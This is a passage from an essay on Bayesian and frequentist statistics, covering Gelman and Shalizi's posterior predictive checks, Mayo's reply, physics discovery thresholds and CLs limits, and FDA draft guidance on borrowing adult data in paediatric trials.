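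As with the factory's machines, a frequentist test of fit would show that the list of hypotheses is incomplete, because 5,050 heads is 19 standard deviations from one hypothesis's prediction and 21 from the other's. Jaynes warns in his preface that no amount of new data can remove a false premise from a model that nobody questions. He recommended using a model that allows for whatever one hopes to detect, but this helps only with faults that someone has thought of.

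Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi, an American statistician who is sceptical of Bayesian philosophy, focused on this problem in a 2013 article, *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*. They objected to ranking rival models by posterior probability because social scientists know all their models are false, so the probability that one is true is of little use. They thought good Bayesians assume a model, work out its consequences, look for conflicts with the data and then improve it. On this view, Bayes' theorem is used for deduction within a model, and scientists learn mainly by finding out where models fail.

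They recommend *posterior predictive checks*. Suppose 100 tosses give 59 heads in long runs, with only 20 changes between heads and tails. If the statistician assumes independent tosses, the posterior for the chance of heads is about 0.59, give or take 0.05, which looks sensible. To check the model, the statistician draws values from this posterior and simulates 100 tosses with each. The simulated series have about 48 changes on average and almost never fewer than 30, so the model doesn't account for the long runs.

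The check violates the likelihood principle because it uses a tail area, which Gelman and Shalizi accept. It is also lenient, because it uses the same data to fit the model and to test it.

Mayo welcomed Gelman and Shalizi's article in a comment published with it. She argued that this kind of testing is justified by error probabilities, not Bayes' theorem, and so needs a frequentist foundation. She also asked what their priors mean if they are neither beliefs nor frequencies. Gelman and Shalizi treat a prior as one more testable assumption in the model, which explains how to use a prior better than it explains what its probabilities mean. Jaynes had also valued failed predictions, but he wanted to use probability theory to compare a model with its alternatives as well.

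### What scientists and regulators do now

Bayesian methods are far more common than when Jaynes began, partly because of increased computing power. Since about 1990, statisticians have used *Markov chain Monte Carlo*, in which a computer moves among parameter values and visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. Zellner noted that such techniques could solve problems that had seemed intractable a few years earlier.

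*Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* presents Bayesian probability as a single framework for calibrating models, choosing between them and planning experiments. It notes that a single biomechanics simulation can take hours or weeks, while reliable estimates of uncertainty need thousands to millions of runs. Researchers therefore fit a fast approximation to a manageable number of runs and use it in place of the full simulation.

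Particle physicists still announce discoveries by a frequentist rule. The result must lie at least five standard errors from what existing theory predicts, which corresponds to a one-sided p-value of about 3 in 10 million. In 2025 the LHCb experiment at CERN reported for the first time that a baryon, a particle made of three quarks, decays at a different rate from its antimatter counterpart, with a difference 5.2 standard errors from zero. The rule is strict partly because physicists search in many places and have seen weaker signals disappear. A Bayesian would account for this by giving each new effect a low prior probability.

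Frequentist and Bayesian results come closer together when physicists search for a signal and find none. Suppose an experiment records 3 events where the background alone should give 5. The simple frequentist 90 per cent upper limit on the signal is 1.7 events, which is suspiciously tight because the background happened to be low. Experiments at CERN's Large Hadron Collider commonly use a method called CLs, which divides the p-value by the probability that the background alone would give 3 or fewer events. This raises the limit to 3.7 events, and a Bayesian with a flat prior gets exactly the same limit.

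Drug regulators are moving towards Bayesian methods while still checking error rates. The US FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics*, draft guidance from January 2026, covers their use for a trial's main conclusion. It discusses how to borrow data from earlier trials, choose a standard for success and evaluate how the design would perform. The FDA expects the methods to be especially valuable for rare diseases and for children, where patients are few. *FDA signals long-awaited embrace of Bayesian methods in drug and biologic trials*, a commentary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, notes that Bayesian methods previously had a limited role in pivotal drug trials. Companies will have to justify their use of earlier data and show that it doesn't bias the results.

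Suppose a company tests a drug in 20 children and counts it as a success if the posterior probability that more than half of children respond is at least 0.95. With a uniform prior, at least 14 of the 20 have to respond. If 70 per cent of adults responded in an earlier trial, and the company counts this evidence as equivalent to 20 more children, 14 of whom responded, then only 12 of the 20 children in the new trial have to respond.

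| True response rate in children | Chance of success, uniform prior | Chance of success, borrowing from adults |
|---|---|---|
| 70 per cent | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| 50 per cent | 0.06 | 0.25 |

Borrowing makes the trial much more likely to succeed if children respond as adults do, but it quadruples the chance of a false success if the drug works less well in children. A Bayesian can reply that the adult results make a rate of 50 per cent unlikely in children. A regulator who isn't sure that children resemble adults will want to see the chance of a false success, shown in the second row.

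Jaynes's forecast about artificial intelligence turned out badly. In 1990 he predicted that the field would continue to stumble until researchers recognised that abandoning Bayesian probability had been "a disastrous error". Bayesian networks became popular in the 1990s, but the most capable systems today are large neural networks. Engineers train these by adjusting a single set of weights until it predicts the training data well, without calculating a posterior over possible sets of weights.
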